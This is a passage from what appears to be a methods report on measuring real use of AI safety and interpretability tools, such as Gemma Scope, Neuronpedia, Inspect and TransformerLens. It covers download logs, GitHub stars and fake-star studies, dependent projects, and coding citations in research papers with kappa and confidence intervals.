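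An add-on to Enterprise Plus, the most expensive plan, provides a log of individual requests. Each row includes the time, the type of request, the country, the software that sent it, and a scrambled code for the user's account, or for their IP address if they weren't logged in. A publisher can use these logs to separate real downloads from HEAD requests and to estimate the number of distinct downloaders. The estimate will miss some people, because a whole office may share one IP address, and count others more than once, because one researcher may appear under an account code at work and several address codes on rented servers.

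These logs cover requests for all of an organisation's models, so they might include the Gemma Scope repositories that have no public download count. If Google has the add-on, it may be able to estimate how many people downloaded SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. But the listed columns don't include the requested file's name, so the logs wouldn't show which SAEs people chose from a repository. A researcher without access can ask the publisher for a few totals, such as distinct downloaders per month, excluding HEAD requests and the publisher's own staff.

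### How two studies clean the counts

Two large studies of open AI models use Hugging Face downloads, and both had to deal with automated traffic. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, worked partly from inside Hugging Face and had access to its internal data from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted at most one download per user per day and dropped models with fewer than 200 total downloads. The remaining 851,000 of 1.88 million models accounted for 97.6 per cent of all downloads.

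Even after this cleaning, models from before 2023 had an implausibly large share of downloads. Longpre and colleagues attribute this to old software that keeps loading the same models. For example, vLLM, a program for running language models, downloads the small model OPT-125M whenever its automated tests run, though few people still use that model for anything else. To reduce the effect of such downloads, many of their results count only downloads made within a year of a model's creation. They argue that a better or more efficient version has usually appeared by then.

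These filters suit a study of market shares better than a study of safety tools. An SAE release that ten research groups depend on might have fewer than 200 downloads, so the filters would drop it. The one-year limit would remove every download of the original Gemma Scope after the summer of 2025. A newer release doesn't replace an SAE the way a newer chatbot replaces an old one, because an SAE fits the model it was trained on. Anyone who studies Gemma 2 still needs SAEs for Gemma 2. An analyst of safety tools could keep the limit of one download per user per day, but should report results with and without the other two filters.

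For *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked about 1,500 language models. Hugging Face gave them monthly download figures for six leading organisations from November 2023 to July 2025. Since then, they have recorded each public model's all-time download total daily, a method anyone can copy.

They cleaned the older figures by removing unusual spikes, using the interquartile range, which is the spread of the middle half of the daily values. In the usual form of this test, a day is an outlier if

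$$d_t>Q_3+2.5\,(Q_3-Q_1)$$

where a quarter of days fall below $Q_1$ and a quarter above $Q_3$. If the middle half of days have between 100 and 140 downloads, any day above 240 is an outlier. The test removes sudden bursts but not a server that downloads the same model every day, because steady automation becomes part of the normal range. It can also remove real interest, such as the rush after a popular tutorial.

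From August 2025, the study adds unfiltered monthly increases to the filtered history. The joined line has no visible jump, but only the later part includes spikes, so the change of method could explain some of the apparent acceleration after that date. The March 2026 figures also predate the falls in all-time totals in June 2026. If those falls corrected earlier overcounting, some of the published totals may be too high.

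*The ATOM Report* adjusts download counts for model size and age, a method that would also work well for safety tools. Small models get far more downloads than large ones, partly because they take little compute to run in automated tests, and older models have had more time to accumulate downloads. Lambert and Brand therefore divide a model's downloads by those of the tenth-ranked model of similar size at the same age. Qwen3.5-4B had 2.4 million downloads 30 days after release, and the tenth-ranked model in its class had about 500,000, which gives a score of 4.8. An analyst could similarly compare a new set of SAEs with earlier sets at the same age, provided that Hugging Face counted downloads the same way for all of them. Gemma Scope would be the natural benchmark, so Google has another reason to fix its missing download count.

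Neither study measures what happens after a download, such as a company running its own stored copy for years. People can also use a model on someone else's servers without downloading it. By January 2026, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, released a month earlier, was generating 27.2 per cent of the text that Lambert and Brand tracked on OpenRouter, a service that provides access to hosted models. Its Hugging Face downloads showed no comparable rise. Longpre and colleagues rejected OpenRouter as a measure of use because its users and models are unrepresentative. That is a good reason not to estimate overall market share from OpenRouter, but its data still show use that download counts miss.

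### Use without a download

SAEs have their own hosted service, Neuronpedia, the grant-funded website with the Gemma Scope demonstration. According to Neuronpedia's *Introduction*, its tools need no set-up or graphics processor. A visitor can look up a feature, run their own text to see which features respond, or strengthen a feature and see how the model's answer changes. Programs can do the same through an API, an interface for automated requests. Neuronpedia hosts both Gemma Scope releases, and its servers need only one copy of an SAE to handle all of this use, so it hardly affects the download count.

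The best published evidence of hosted Gemma Scope use comes from attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how features influence one another as a model produces an answer. Lin (2025) reported in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* that users had generated almost 5,000 of them by mid-June 2025. At that time the site could generate graphs only for Gemma 2 2B, using Gemma Scope's transcoders, which are similar to SAEs and predict the output of one part of a model from its input. Generating a graph therefore meant running part of Gemma Scope, which is stronger evidence of use than a download. The number of people who made the graphs is unknown, and one researcher could have made hundreds.

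By August 2025 the number of graphs had passed 7,000, according to a joint report by several laboratories, with an opening section by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath. The software behind the graphs had added other models by then, so some of the roughly 2,000 new graphs may not come from Gemma Scope.

Lin also reported a record of 100,000 API calls in a day. One script could make that many calls, so the record does not necessarily mean a large audience. For example, testing every feature of one of the narrowest Gemma Scope SAEs on six sentences would take about 98,000 calls if each test needed its own call. Neuronpedia limits how many calls each user can make, but it had raised the limit for a few researchers, so a handful of accounts may have made most of the calls.

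Figures for visitors are scarcer. Similarweb (2026), a company that estimates web traffic, ranked Neuronpedia about 1.2 millionth among the world's websites in April 2026, with an average visit of 49 seconds and two pages. Such estimates are rough for small sites. The short average suggests that many visits are quick looks, but it is not much help in understanding researchers who stay longer or use the API. In November 2026, Neuronpedia announced 1.3 million "community explanations", which are descriptions of what parts of models respond to. People are unlikely to have written so many by hand, so the figure is a better measure of the amount of material on the site than of the number of contributors.

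Neuronpedia already collects records that could help answer more useful questions. Its *Privacy Policy & Terms of Use* (2025) describes anonymous visit statistics, user accounts, and stored results from searches and steering experiments, in which a user changes the strength of a feature.

| Record | What it could show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Page visits | Interest in each release | Includes brief visits and possibly bots |
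| Saved searches and steering results | How often people run SAEs on their own text | Leaves out one-off tests of a single feature, which the site doesn't save |
| Accounts | How many people come back | Misses people who don't log in |
| API calls per account | Whether use is spread out or concentrated | One script can make thousands of calls |

These records link activity to particular SAEs, so unlike Hugging Face's request logs, they could show which parts of Gemma Scope people find useful. That would help Google DeepMind decide what to include in any future release, at a time when it has given fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority (*Announcing Gemma Scope 2*).

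Publishing such figures need not expose anyone's research. Neuronpedia doesn't let other people browse a user's searches, and it promises to leave email and IP addresses out of the data it shares. Monthly totals would be consistent with both commitments, as long as very small groups were merged so that nobody could identify an individual laboratory.

Even complete logs from Neuronpedia's website would miss activity on private copies. Neuronpedia released its code in March 2025, and *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (Lin, 2025) explained how to run a private copy with one's own models and data. A company studying an unreleased model would have good reason to do this, and its activity would stay on its own servers. The counts of website users and downloaders also shouldn't be added together, because a researcher may explore features on the website and later download the SAE for a larger experiment.

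A good request to Neuronpedia would therefore be limited to three figures for each month of 2026: how many accounts ran their own text through a Gemma Scope SAE, how many of those accounts had also done so the month before, and what share of the activity came from the ten busiest accounts.

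## Reading stars, contributors and dependent projects

An investigator can trace some of a tool's users individually through GitHub's records, but not through download counts. People star, copy, ask questions about and change a project under an account name, and public projects list the packages they need. These records cover only public activity, though, and stars, the best-known of them, are the weakest evidence of use.

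### What each action requires of a person

The table runs from the weakest evidence of use to the strongest.

| Action | What the person does | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Star | Clicks a button while logged in | They noticed the tool |
| Fork | Copies the repository to their own account | They may plan to change it |
| Issue | Writes a question, request or bug report | They have probably tried it |
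| Outside contribution | Changes the code or documentation and submits the change | They have probably run it and care how it works |
| Declared dependency | Names the tool in the file that lists their project's requirements | Their project installs it and probably calls it |

People star a repository to bookmark it, to show approval to their followers or to support its maintainer, as Shen and Sood note. A long list of open issues can mean either busy users or a neglected project. The order in the table has exceptions. For example, a bug report with Inspect's error output shows that someone ran Inspect, whereas a project can list Inspect as a requirement without ever calling it. The rows also overlap, because outsiders usually fork a repository before proposing a change to it.

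Inspect had 1,281 stars and 286 forks at the end of August 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms. By early September, 192 accounts had opened issues and 155 had proposed changes. Three accounts, two of which seem to belong to the same person, made 1,000 of the 1,613 proposals, and at least one of the 155 was a bot. Accounts without maintainers' rights, however, opened 427 of the 496 issues, and 116 accounts opened exactly one. For a tool like this, it is better to look for users among the people who open issues than among the contributors.

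### Four measures of 51 agent frameworks

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ADK Arena*, compared four measures of adoption for 51 Python frameworks for building AI agents. They collected stars, monthly PyPI downloads, the number of repositories that GitHub lists as dependents, and the number of hits in a code search of requirement files. These are some of their figures for April 2026:

| Framework | Stars | Monthly downloads | Dependent repositories | Code-search hits |
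|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | 135,200 | 233.1 million | 279,700 | 32,000 |
| MetaGPT | 67,500 | 42,000 | 122 | 150 |
| AutoGen | 57,500 | 1.4 million | 4,100 | 2,000 |
| Google ADK | 19,300 | 6.4 million | Not available | 4,900 |
| Anthropic SDK | 3,300 | 103.8 million | 50,000 | 22,900 |

AutoGen ranks third by stars but thirteenth by downloads, and MetaGPT ranks second by stars but only 26th by downloads. Huang and colleagues suggest that Microsoft's original AutoGen repository collected its stars before a breakaway version, AG2, divided the users. A star total covers a project's whole life, and people who stop using a tool have little reason to remove their star. By contrast, many other projects install the Anthropic SDK, but few people star it.

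Huang and colleagues report that the top five packages account for over 93 per cent of downloads, although the figures in their table add up to about 91.5 per cent. An average across all 51 frameworks would therefore mostly reflect LangChain's downloads.

They conclude that stars and downloads "diverge sharply", which is true of some frameworks but not of the whole set. Across the 48 frameworks on PyPI, their figures give a rank correlation of about 0.75, where 1 would mean that stars and downloads put the frameworks in the same order. Most of that agreement comes from the difference between famous and obscure frameworks. Among the 14 with more than a million monthly downloads, the correlation is about zero. Stars can distinguish a well-known tool from an unknown one, but they are a poor way to choose between two tools of similar popularity, which is what a funder usually has to do.

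Even these findings may not carry over to small research tools. Huang and colleagues searched only for GitHub projects with at least 1,000 stars, and the interpretability library tuned-lens had 512 in August 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms. Commercial frameworks get many of their downloads from automated deployments, while a researcher may run an interpretability library by hand in a notebook. *Launch-Day Diffusion* (2025) cites earlier work that associated stars with thorough documentation and regular maintenance, but code released with a safety paper may have neither and still be useful to the few groups that need it. For safety benchmarks, stars and citations (both adjusted for age) have a moderate correlation of 0.47, according to *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (2026).

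### Bought stars

Stars can also be bought for as little as ten cents each. At that price, matching Inspect's August 2025 star count would cost about $128.

The main study of this trade is *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*, by He, Kapravelos and colleagues (2024). They searched the public record of GitHub activity from July 2019 to December 2024 for accounts that starred a single repository and then did almost nothing else, and for groups of accounts that repeatedly starred the same repositories within a short time. To count as a group, at least 50 accounts had to act on at least 10 repositories, and each repository had to get at least 25 stars from them within 30 days.

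The search found about 6 million suspected fake stars. Sellers' accounts also star popular projects to look normal, so a repository with some fake stars hasn't necessarily bought any. To allow for this, He and colleagues kept only repositories that had gained more than 50 suspected stars in one month, and only if those stars made up over half of that month's stars and over a tenth of the lifetime total. About 90 per cent of the resulting 18,617 repositories had disappeared from GitHub by January 2025, compared with 5 per cent of a random sample, so the method was clearly picking out abnormal repositories. It also found 81 per cent of the repositories in a known malware campaign.

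Most of the deleted repositories had names that suggested pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots, and He and colleagues think they were mainly meant to spread malware. Among the repositories that remained, AI projects were the largest group that looked legitimate, and many of these were code for academic papers or start-up products. A safety tool's stars therefore can't be assumed genuine just because the tool comes from researchers.

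The method is less useful for checking one small tool, because it ignores repositories with fewer than 50 suspected stars, and 40 bought stars would matter a lot to a project that has 100. Some flagged repositories will also be innocent, so He and colleagues avoid naming any that are not obviously malicious. An investigator can instead look at when the stars arrived and how old the accounts are. The stars that Shen and Sood bought for an experiment all came from accounts created around the same day.

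Other records can also help check star counts. Of the 18,617 repositories with fake stars, only 229 had published packages, and more than three-quarters of those packages had no dependent repository. The repositories also had few issues or proposed changes, which are harder to fake than stars. Malviya-Thakur, Milewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters in the Age of AI*, expect AI to make artificial code changes and issue discussions easier to produce, but they present this as a projected risk that nobody has yet measured.

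### Do false counts change what people install?

Bought stars add error to a tool's star count whether or not they influence anyone. If they persuade developers to install the tool, the later use is real, but the purchase has given the tool an unfair advantage or helped to spread malware. Detecting fake stars lets researchers correct the count, but only an experiment can show whether the stars change developers' behaviour.

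They might, since three out of four developers in a survey cited by *Cross-Ecosystem Packages As Multilingual* (2026) considered stars before using or contributing to a project. Shen and Sood tested the effect with 622 Python packages that first appeared on PyPI in one week of April 2023. They randomly chose 100, asked people they knew to star them, and bought 50 more stars each for 25 of these. The median number of stars rose by 20 in the group without purchases and by 69 in the group with them.

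Neither group's downloads differed detectably from those of the untouched packages at any check through October. Forks, issues and proposed changes didn't rise either. Most of the bought stars later disappeared, probably because GitHub removed them, and the median number of stars in the group with purchases fell from about 70 to 22.

In the second experiment, Shen and Sood used a script to inflate download counts. The journal version covers 23,965 packages, of which they treated 4,823. One month later, the median treated package was 75 downloads ahead of the median untreated one, roughly what the script had added. The gap stayed between 72 and 75 over the next three months. If the higher count had attracted developers, the gap should have grown. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the gap's growth runs from −0.1 to 0.1 downloads a day, so any lasting effect on a typical package was tiny.

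A few hugely popular packages dominate the average, however, and its interval is wide enough to include a gain of about 611,000 downloads per package over the period. The experiments also couldn't detect whether any one important organisation adopted a package because of its stars.

The download result is also a weak test of persuasion because PyPI's own pages didn't display download counts in 2023. Developers would have had to look up the inflated number on another site, and many probably never saw it. The star experiment is a better test because GitHub shows stars prominently, but only 25 packages received bought stars, all of them new and obscure. Shen and Sood gave each package one modest boost, while a commercial campaign might add thousands of stars over months.

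He and colleagues found that a 1 per cent increase in fake stars was associated with 0.07 per cent more real stars the next month and 0.03 per cent more the month after, followed by a slight loss. The study was observational, and maintainers who buy stars may differ from others in ways that also affect a project's growth. Shen and Sood saw no extra real stars in their experiment.

The evidence so far suggests that buying a few dozen stars doesn't get an unknown package adopted. Neither study tested the effect on AI coding agents or on funders, who may look at a star count in a grant application without trying the software.

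### Finding dependents

Dependent projects are better evidence than stars, but no single list is complete. There are four places to look, shown here for Inspect:

1. GitHub's dependency graph. On the repository's page, open "Insights", then "Dependency graph", then "Dependents". GitHub builds this list from manifests, which name a project's requirements, and lock files, which record the exact versions of the packages it installs.
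2. Package registries. Ecosyste.ms counts the published packages that require a given tool. This is useful for finding software built on Inspect, but it misses research code that nobody has published as a package.
3. Requirement files. In GitHub's code search, look for `inspect-ai` and `inspect_ai` with `path:requirements.txt`, and again with `path:pyproject.toml`.
4. Import statements. Search for `"from inspect_ai"` and `"import inspect_ai"` to find code that loads the tool without declaring it.

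GitHub lists only public dependents, and its counts are approximate, according to GitHub's *Exploring the dependencies of a repository*. The "Used by" box appears on a project's front page only if more than 100 repositories depend on the package, as GitHub's *About the dependency graph* explains. A small interpretability library without the box may still have dozens of dependents. The list can also include indirect dependents. For example, a project that requires SAELens may have TransformerLens in its lock file, even if its developers never chose TransformerLens.

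It is worth counting dependent projects in more than one way. In September 2025, Ecosyste.ms listed Inspect with 1.94 million monthly downloads but no dependent packages or repositories. The zero for repositories can't be right, because the companion collection inspect-evals requires Inspect. Huang and colleagues found the same problem with Google's agent framework, which had no dependent count on GitHub but 4,900 hits in requirement files. They attribute the missing count to GitHub's slow indexing of newer packages.

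Code search can overcount active projects. Lagent, a small framework, had 2,700 hits in requirement files but only 3,200 downloads a month and 174 dependent repositories. If all those hits were active projects, each would account for little more than one download a month. Many are probably abandoned projects or copies of the same file.

Searching for import statements finds dependencies that requirement files miss, because many projects don't declare everything they load. Huang and colleagues examined 54 links between the agent frameworks, leaving out tests and examples. In 40 of them, one framework's code imported another without declaring it. Only 6 were both declared and imported, and the other 8 were declared but never imported. A search of requirement files alone would have missed most of the imported links, and more than half of the links it found would have been unused. The undeclared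 share is probably lower in ordinary research code, because agent frameworks often include optional connectors to one another.

None of the four methods can detect use in private code, which is a serious gap for safety tools because AI companies do much of their testing on internal systems. Copied code is almost as hard to find. If a researcher pastes one TransformerLens function into their own file, a search for import statements will miss it, but a search for a distinctive line from that function may find it.

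Notebooks make the use of interpretability tools particularly hard to count. The *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook* contains a command that installs TransformerLens directly from GitHub. Someone who works from a copy needs no requirements file and doesn't download the library from PyPI. A search for imports may find the copy if they put it on GitHub, but not if it stays in their Google Drive. Projects on other code hosts need a separate search.

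### Grading the list

A raw list of dependents contains a lot of clutter. Hugging Face's *transformers metrics* collects GitHub's list for transformers, a popular library for running language models. The list has 27,067 repositories, only 140 of which have more than 1,000 stars. The rest may include important research, but also half-finished experiments and homework. Five checks bring such a list closer to a count of users.

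1. Remove forks and copies of the tool itself. Ecosyste.ms lists a personal fork of TransformerLens with no stars, for example. A fork like this contains all of the library's own import statements, so it could look like a dependent in a code search.
2. Separate course exercises and tutorials. Forty students who complete the same assignment have run the tool, but they are better evidence of its value for teaching than of forty research projects.
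3. Mark inactive projects, using a rule such as no code changes for 12 months. Code for a finished paper often stops changing on publication, so it should stay in a count of past use and leave a count of current use.
4. Group repositories by owner, and put the tool's own developers in a separate group. A laboratory with 15 repositories that use Inspect is one adopter.
5. Open the code and check whether it calls the tool. For Inspect, this could mean finding a test that the project defines and a script that runs it. An import that nothing else in the code refers to is a leftover.

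Each remaining project gets one of three grades: it calls the tool in maintained code, calls it in inactive code, or lists it as a dependency but doesn't call it. The grader should save a link to the line with the call so someone else can check the grade.

A list of thousands is too long to grade by hand, but a random sample is enough. If a share $p$ of $n$ sampled owners passes, the 95 per cent margin of error is about

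$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Suppose a search finds 4,000 owners, and 50 of a random 200 own maintained code that calls the tool. The share is 25 per cent, plus or minus 6 points, so the estimate is between 760 and 1,240 owners. Sampling owners is better than sampling repositories, because an owner with many repositories would otherwise be more likely to be selected.

Ecosyste.ms listed no dependents of Inspect, but the accounts that opened issues or proposed changes can be grouped in the same way. Seven have "Apollo" in their names, which fits Apollo Research's switch to Inspect. They count as at most seven people and as one organisation. Other names suggest links to Anthropic, Palisade Research and the chip company Groq. About 20 of the accounts that proposed changes appear from their names to belong to staff of the UK AI Security Institute or its parent department, and these should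 be grouped with the developers. Account names don't prove affiliation, because people choose their own and keep old accounts when they change jobs. The next step is to read what each person wrote and ask whether their team still uses the tool.

### Counting organisations

Grouping accounts by hand finds only organisations whose staff are active on GitHub. Scarf, a company that tracks open-source downloads, tries to identify organisations from the downloads themselves. Scarf's *Ollama Ahead of Azure?* introduces an index that ranks AI providers by how many distinct organisations download packages associated with them each day. An organisation counts once per provider per day, so a test server that reinstalls a package every few minutes has no more weight than a company that downloads it once.

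The same rule would be useful for evaluation frameworks, but summing daily counts of organisations doesn't give a monthly count. One organisation that downloads Inspect every day in June would add 30 to the sum. Another that keeps Inspect on an internal server may appear on only one day, even if its staff use the tool all month. An analyst needs the number of distinct organisations over the whole month, and should also check how many downloaded it again in a later month.

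Scarf's index is limited as evidence on safety tools because it ranks providers such as OpenAI and Amazon rather than individual research packages, and covers only downloads that Scarf or its partner registries can track. Scarf acknowledges that downloads don't show how much anyone uses a model. Its description of the index doesn't explain how it identifies organisations, so outsiders can't tell how it classifies a researcher who works from home or on a rented server. Scarf also has a commercial interest in the results, since it offers more detailed and historical data on request.

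A maintainer considering buying such data for Inspect could first check whether it includes organisations already known to use the tool. If Apollo Research and a few other confirmed users are missing, the total is too low, and the maintainer will have some idea of which kinds of organisation the data misses. Malviya-Thakur and colleagues recommend reporting named adopters and dependent projects alongside raw download totals, and readers can check a list of names.

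## Finding real use in research papers

Research papers can reveal users who leave no trace on GitHub, because a group that keeps its code private may still say in its methods section that it ran TransformerLens. A citation count can overstate use, because most citations of a tool don't mean that the researchers ran it, but it can also understate use, because many people who run a tool never cite it. The only way to measure these errors is to read some of the papers.

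### What a citation can mean

Valenzuela, Ha and Etzioni (2015), in *Identifying Meaningful Citations*, sorted 465 citations between papers on language processing into four classes: related work, comparison, use and extension. Only 14.6 per cent were use or extension. Two experts classified a subset and chose the same class for 83.6 per cent of the citations, so the distinctions are fairly easy for people who know the field.

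Citations of TransformerLens fall into the same classes. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) cites it as background, in a list of interpretability software. *FlexModel* (2023) cites it for comparison. It presents a rival library and states that TransformerLens has few features for models spread over several machines. A paper that reports activations recorded with TransformerLens has used it. Prisma extends it, since *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024) describes Prisma as a library based on TransformerLens.

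A paper can belong to different classes for different tools. *nnterp* (2025) mentions TransformerLens as background, but it presents a wrapper around another library, NNsight, according to Nakauchi's *Survey of tools for mechanistic interpretability of transformer language models* (2026). The paper therefore counts as an extension of NNsight.

The four classes need some adjustment for software. Valenzuela and colleagues treat comparison as incidental, but authors who time their own library against TransformerLens have to run TransformerLens. The scheme also counts re-implementing someone's method as use, although a person who rewrites a program from its description hasn't run the original. It is safer to record both the tool's role in each paper and whether the authors ran the tool.

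The gap between citing and using is also large for AI models. Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier*, examined about 522,000 papers that cite reusable AI models. Over the most recent five years, counting every citing paper as a user would have overstated adoption by 160 per cent, because only about 38 per cent had run or fine-tuned the model. The share for a safety tool could be higher or lower, so each tool needs its own sample.

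### Missing and misleading citations

Informal mentions of software vastly outnumber formal citations, according to *Best practices in software citation* (2026). *The Reciprocal Impact of Science and Software* (Mockus, 2026) summarises several attempts to measure the problem, including a study of 90 biology articles by Howison and Bullard. They found 286 mentions of software, 43 per cent of them wholly informal, such as a program's name with no reference. Only 28 per cent of the mentions gave any version information, so a paper may show that researchers used TransformerLens but not whether they had moved to version 3.

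Authors who do cite a tool may cite it in different ways. Citations of lme4, a statistics package, are spread across more than ten publications and other items, and a search for any one of these items finds only about half of the citations. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* credits SAELens to "Bloom & Channin", *Interpreto* (2025) to Bloom and Chanin, and Nakauchi to Bloom alone, with a GitHub address. A citation index could easily treat these as three works or fail to match them to anything. Mockus also cites a finding that Semantic Scholar, a large free index, drops 22.9 per cent of direct references to software.

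Researchers sometimes cite a tool's paper without using the tool. For example, a researcher may cite Lieberum and colleagues for how they trained the Gemma Scope SAEs, then train new SAEs without loading the released ones. A funder may care about that influence, but it isn't use of the released weights.

### A procedure for coding papers

The following procedure deals with both kinds of error.

1. Collect citing papers from at least two indexes, such as Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. Search for every item that authors might cite, including the tool's paper, its repository and any archived release.
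2. Search full texts for the tool's name, its name in code and its repository address. For TransformerLens, useful terms are `TransformerLens`, `transformer_lens`, `HookedTransformer` and `TransformerLensOrg`. Inspect is harder because its name is an ordinary verb, so `inspect_ai` is a better search term.
3. Remove duplicates. A preprint and its conference version count as one paper. Put papers by the tool's own developers in a separate group.
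4. Draw a random sample with a random number generator. The first 100 search results are not a random sample, because search engines usually put well-known or closely matching papers first.
5. Have two people classify each paper separately, using written rules.
6. Report how often they agreed, settle the disagreements, and calculate an estimate with an interval.

The choice of database can greatly change how many papers a search finds. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) searched for articles containing "Spanish plume", a weather pattern. Web of Science, which covers only titles, abstracts and keywords, returned 11 results, while Google Scholar, which covers full texts, returned 183. Researchers rarely name an interpretability library in an abstract, so a search without full texts would miss most of the papers that use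 one.

AI research assistants can help find papers, but they miss many when they can't get past paywalls. Al Kalbani and colleagues asked five of them to find a known set of 102 articles. The best found 42, and all five together found 57. When two searched again through a university library login, they found 82 and 79. An investigator who uses such an assistant should record what it could access and keep the full list of papers it named.

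For an SAE release or interpretability library, the written rules might be:

- A paper counts as use if its methods, results, appendix or published code shows that the authors ran the tool for the work they report.
- Running the tool as a baseline counts. Re-implementing it or borrowing an idea from its paper doesn't.
- Looking up features on Neuronpedia gets its own code, because the authors relied on the SAEs without loading them.
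- If the text is unclear, the coder checks the paper's repository. If it is still unclear, the paper goes down as "can't tell".
- A paper that the coders can't open stays in the sample as missing. Replacing it with an easier one would tilt the sample towards open-access work.

Coders should search the whole paper for the tool's name as well as read the sentences around the citation. Trišović and colleagues used only those sentences, and acknowledge that this misses papers that cite a model in the introduction and later use it without citing it again. The search takes a few seconds and catches most such cases.

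### A worked example

Suppose 400 papers cite an interpretability library, and two coders read a random 100 of them. They agree that 20 papers ran the library and 72 didn't, and they disagree about 8. Agreement of 92 per cent sounds impressive, but two people who both answered "no" to almost everything would also agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

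Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. If one coder said yes to 23 papers and the other to 25, chance agreement is $0.23\times0.25+0.77\times0.75=0.635$, and kappa is 0.78. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The coders then discuss the 8 disputed papers and decide that 3 of them ran the library, which brings the total to 23.

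The best estimate is therefore 23 per cent, or 92 of the 400 papers. The Wilson interval, which works better for small shares than the simple margin of error in the previous section, is

$$\frac{p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

With $p=0.23$, $n=100$ and $z=1.96$, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 16 to 32 per cent, or roughly 63 to 129 papers. The interval is slightly wider than necessary because the coders have already read a quarter of the list. Reporting all 400 citations as uses would overstate the estimated number of uses by a factor of more than four.

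The interval accounts only for random sampling error, not for coders' mistakes or papers missing from the list of 400. Suppose the full-text search also finds 80 papers that name the library without citing it. These should form a separate group, since authors who mention a tool only in their methods section are more likely to have run it. If the coders read all 80 and find 40 whose authors ran the library, the estimate rises from 92 papers to 132, with an interval of about 103 to 169.

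### Extracting software mentions automatically

Researchers can read a few hundred papers to study one tool, but a whole field has too many papers to read. For larger studies, they train a language model to mark the words in a text that name software. A second program merges different spellings of the same name, and a third tries to match each name to a code repository.

People label the training examples. Thirty-six student assistants spent two years annotating Softcite, a collection of 4,971 biomedical and economics articles. The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative trained a model on Softcite and applied the model to about 20.7 million papers, mostly biomedical.

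Druskat, Chue Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Don't mention it*, checked samples from this dataset and an earlier one by hand. They found that 54 per cent of the "software mentions" in one sample and 23 per cent in the other weren't software. Only one of the datasets had links to repositories. It had them for 20.5 per cent of the sampled mentions, and 65.4 per cent of those links led to the wrong software. A distinctive name like TransformerLens should cause fewer mistakes than a common word like Inspect, but an investigator would still need to check a sample of the matches.

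Extraction can work better than this. *AI for Monitoring and Classifying Data Used in Research Literature* (2026) tested models that extract dataset names, a task similar to finding papers that mention a red-teaming dataset such as AdvBench. On one collection of papers, the best model found 83 to 87 per cent of the dataset mentions, and over 99 per cent of the mentions it extracted were correct. Even perfect extraction would show only that a paper names a tool, so each mention would still need to be classified as background, comparison, use or extension.

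OpenAlex, a free index of research, plans to do part of that work too, by extracting software mentions from full texts. Its *Linking the world's research to the code it runs on* describes the two-year project, which began in August 2026 with a team led by James Howison. Each mention will come with the surrounding text, a citation type and a confidence score. If the project succeeds, the first two steps of the procedure above will become much faster, and the hand-coded sample will serve as a test of the index's labels.

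### Linking papers to code on a large scale

Mockus linked World of Code, a nearly complete copy of the world's public code repositories, to the research paper indexes Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. The resulting dataset has 71.1 million links, including links from papers to the software they name, from software to the papers it cites, and from projects to the other projects they depend on. The main analysis focuses on 18,247 scientific repositories.

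He checked how many real uses the links capture by comparing them with Softcite's 5,093 hand-annotated mentions. Of these mentions, 19.6 per cent were of proprietary tools such as SPSS, Stata and MATLAB, which have no public repository, so no method based on public code could link more than about 80 per cent of them. This limit matters for a study of all the software scientists use, but not for one of open safety tools, because their code is public by definition.

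The second result is more worrying for anyone studying safety tools. Mockus's sources had scanned 65 Softcite articles that mentioned at least one open tool, but his links connected none of them to the right repository. If those 65 were a random sample, the true success rate would probably be below about 5 per cent. World of Code included the tools, but Mockus's links came mostly from abstracts, web pages and reference lists, where authors seldom mention the software they ran. Softcite's annotators had read the methods sections.

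Different ways of finding links also gave very different results. One method used the text around citations, the other used abstracts and web pages, and they had no papers in common. When Mockus matched a single set of mentions to repositories in two ways, the results agreed on only 30.5 per cent of the links.

These gaps can change a study's conclusions. Mockus asked whether software that many projects depend on also has highly cited papers. He found no detectable relationship among 137 repositories that papers had named (rank correlation 0.05), but a weak positive one among 1,067 repositories that listed their own papers (0.13). When he added more paper-named repositories from the Chan Zuckerberg data, the first correlation rose to 0.14, so the original sample had probably been too small to detect the relationship.

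Softcite covers biomedicine and economics. The failure rate could be lower in machine learning, where papers are often free to read and link to their code, but this needs to be checked. Before using a large database to count papers that ran SAELens, an investigator can easily take 30 papers known to have run it and see how many the database connects to SAELens.

### ETO's ORCA

ORCA, a free website from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University, ranks open-source projects by their activity and their links to research. It is one of the few such public tools with an AI safety category. ETO's *Documentation* explains that for most fields, ORCA searches papers for GitHub addresses and counts how many papers in the field link to each project. It also counts a link when a project's README file cites a paper, even if the paper's authors don't know about the project.

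Experts compiled ORCA's original list of AI safety projects by hand in early 2023, so it can't include SAELens or Gemma Scope, which both came out later. ORCA also doesn't calculate relevance scores for fields with hand-compiled lists, so it can't rank safety tools by their importance to safety research.

ETO states several other limits. ORCA covers only projects on GitHub, lacks the full text of many articles, and leaves out work that companies and governments don't publish. It also doesn't follow dependencies, so a paper that links to SAELens adds nothing to the count for TransformerLens, even though SAELens installs TransformerLens. ORCA is useful for finding candidate tools and comparing their activity over time, but its numbers can't replace a coded sample of papers.

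### Language models as coders

A language model can read thousands of papers for little money, but how useful it is depends on how often it gets the specific question wrong. Al Kalbani and colleagues gave three AI tools the 102 weather articles and asked them, among other things, to judge the role of the term "Spanish plume" in each. Human experts had judged that 18 articles discussed the term substantially and 84 mentioned it in passing.

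| Tool | Real discussions identified | Passing mentions wrongly classed as discussions | Articles classed as discussions | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
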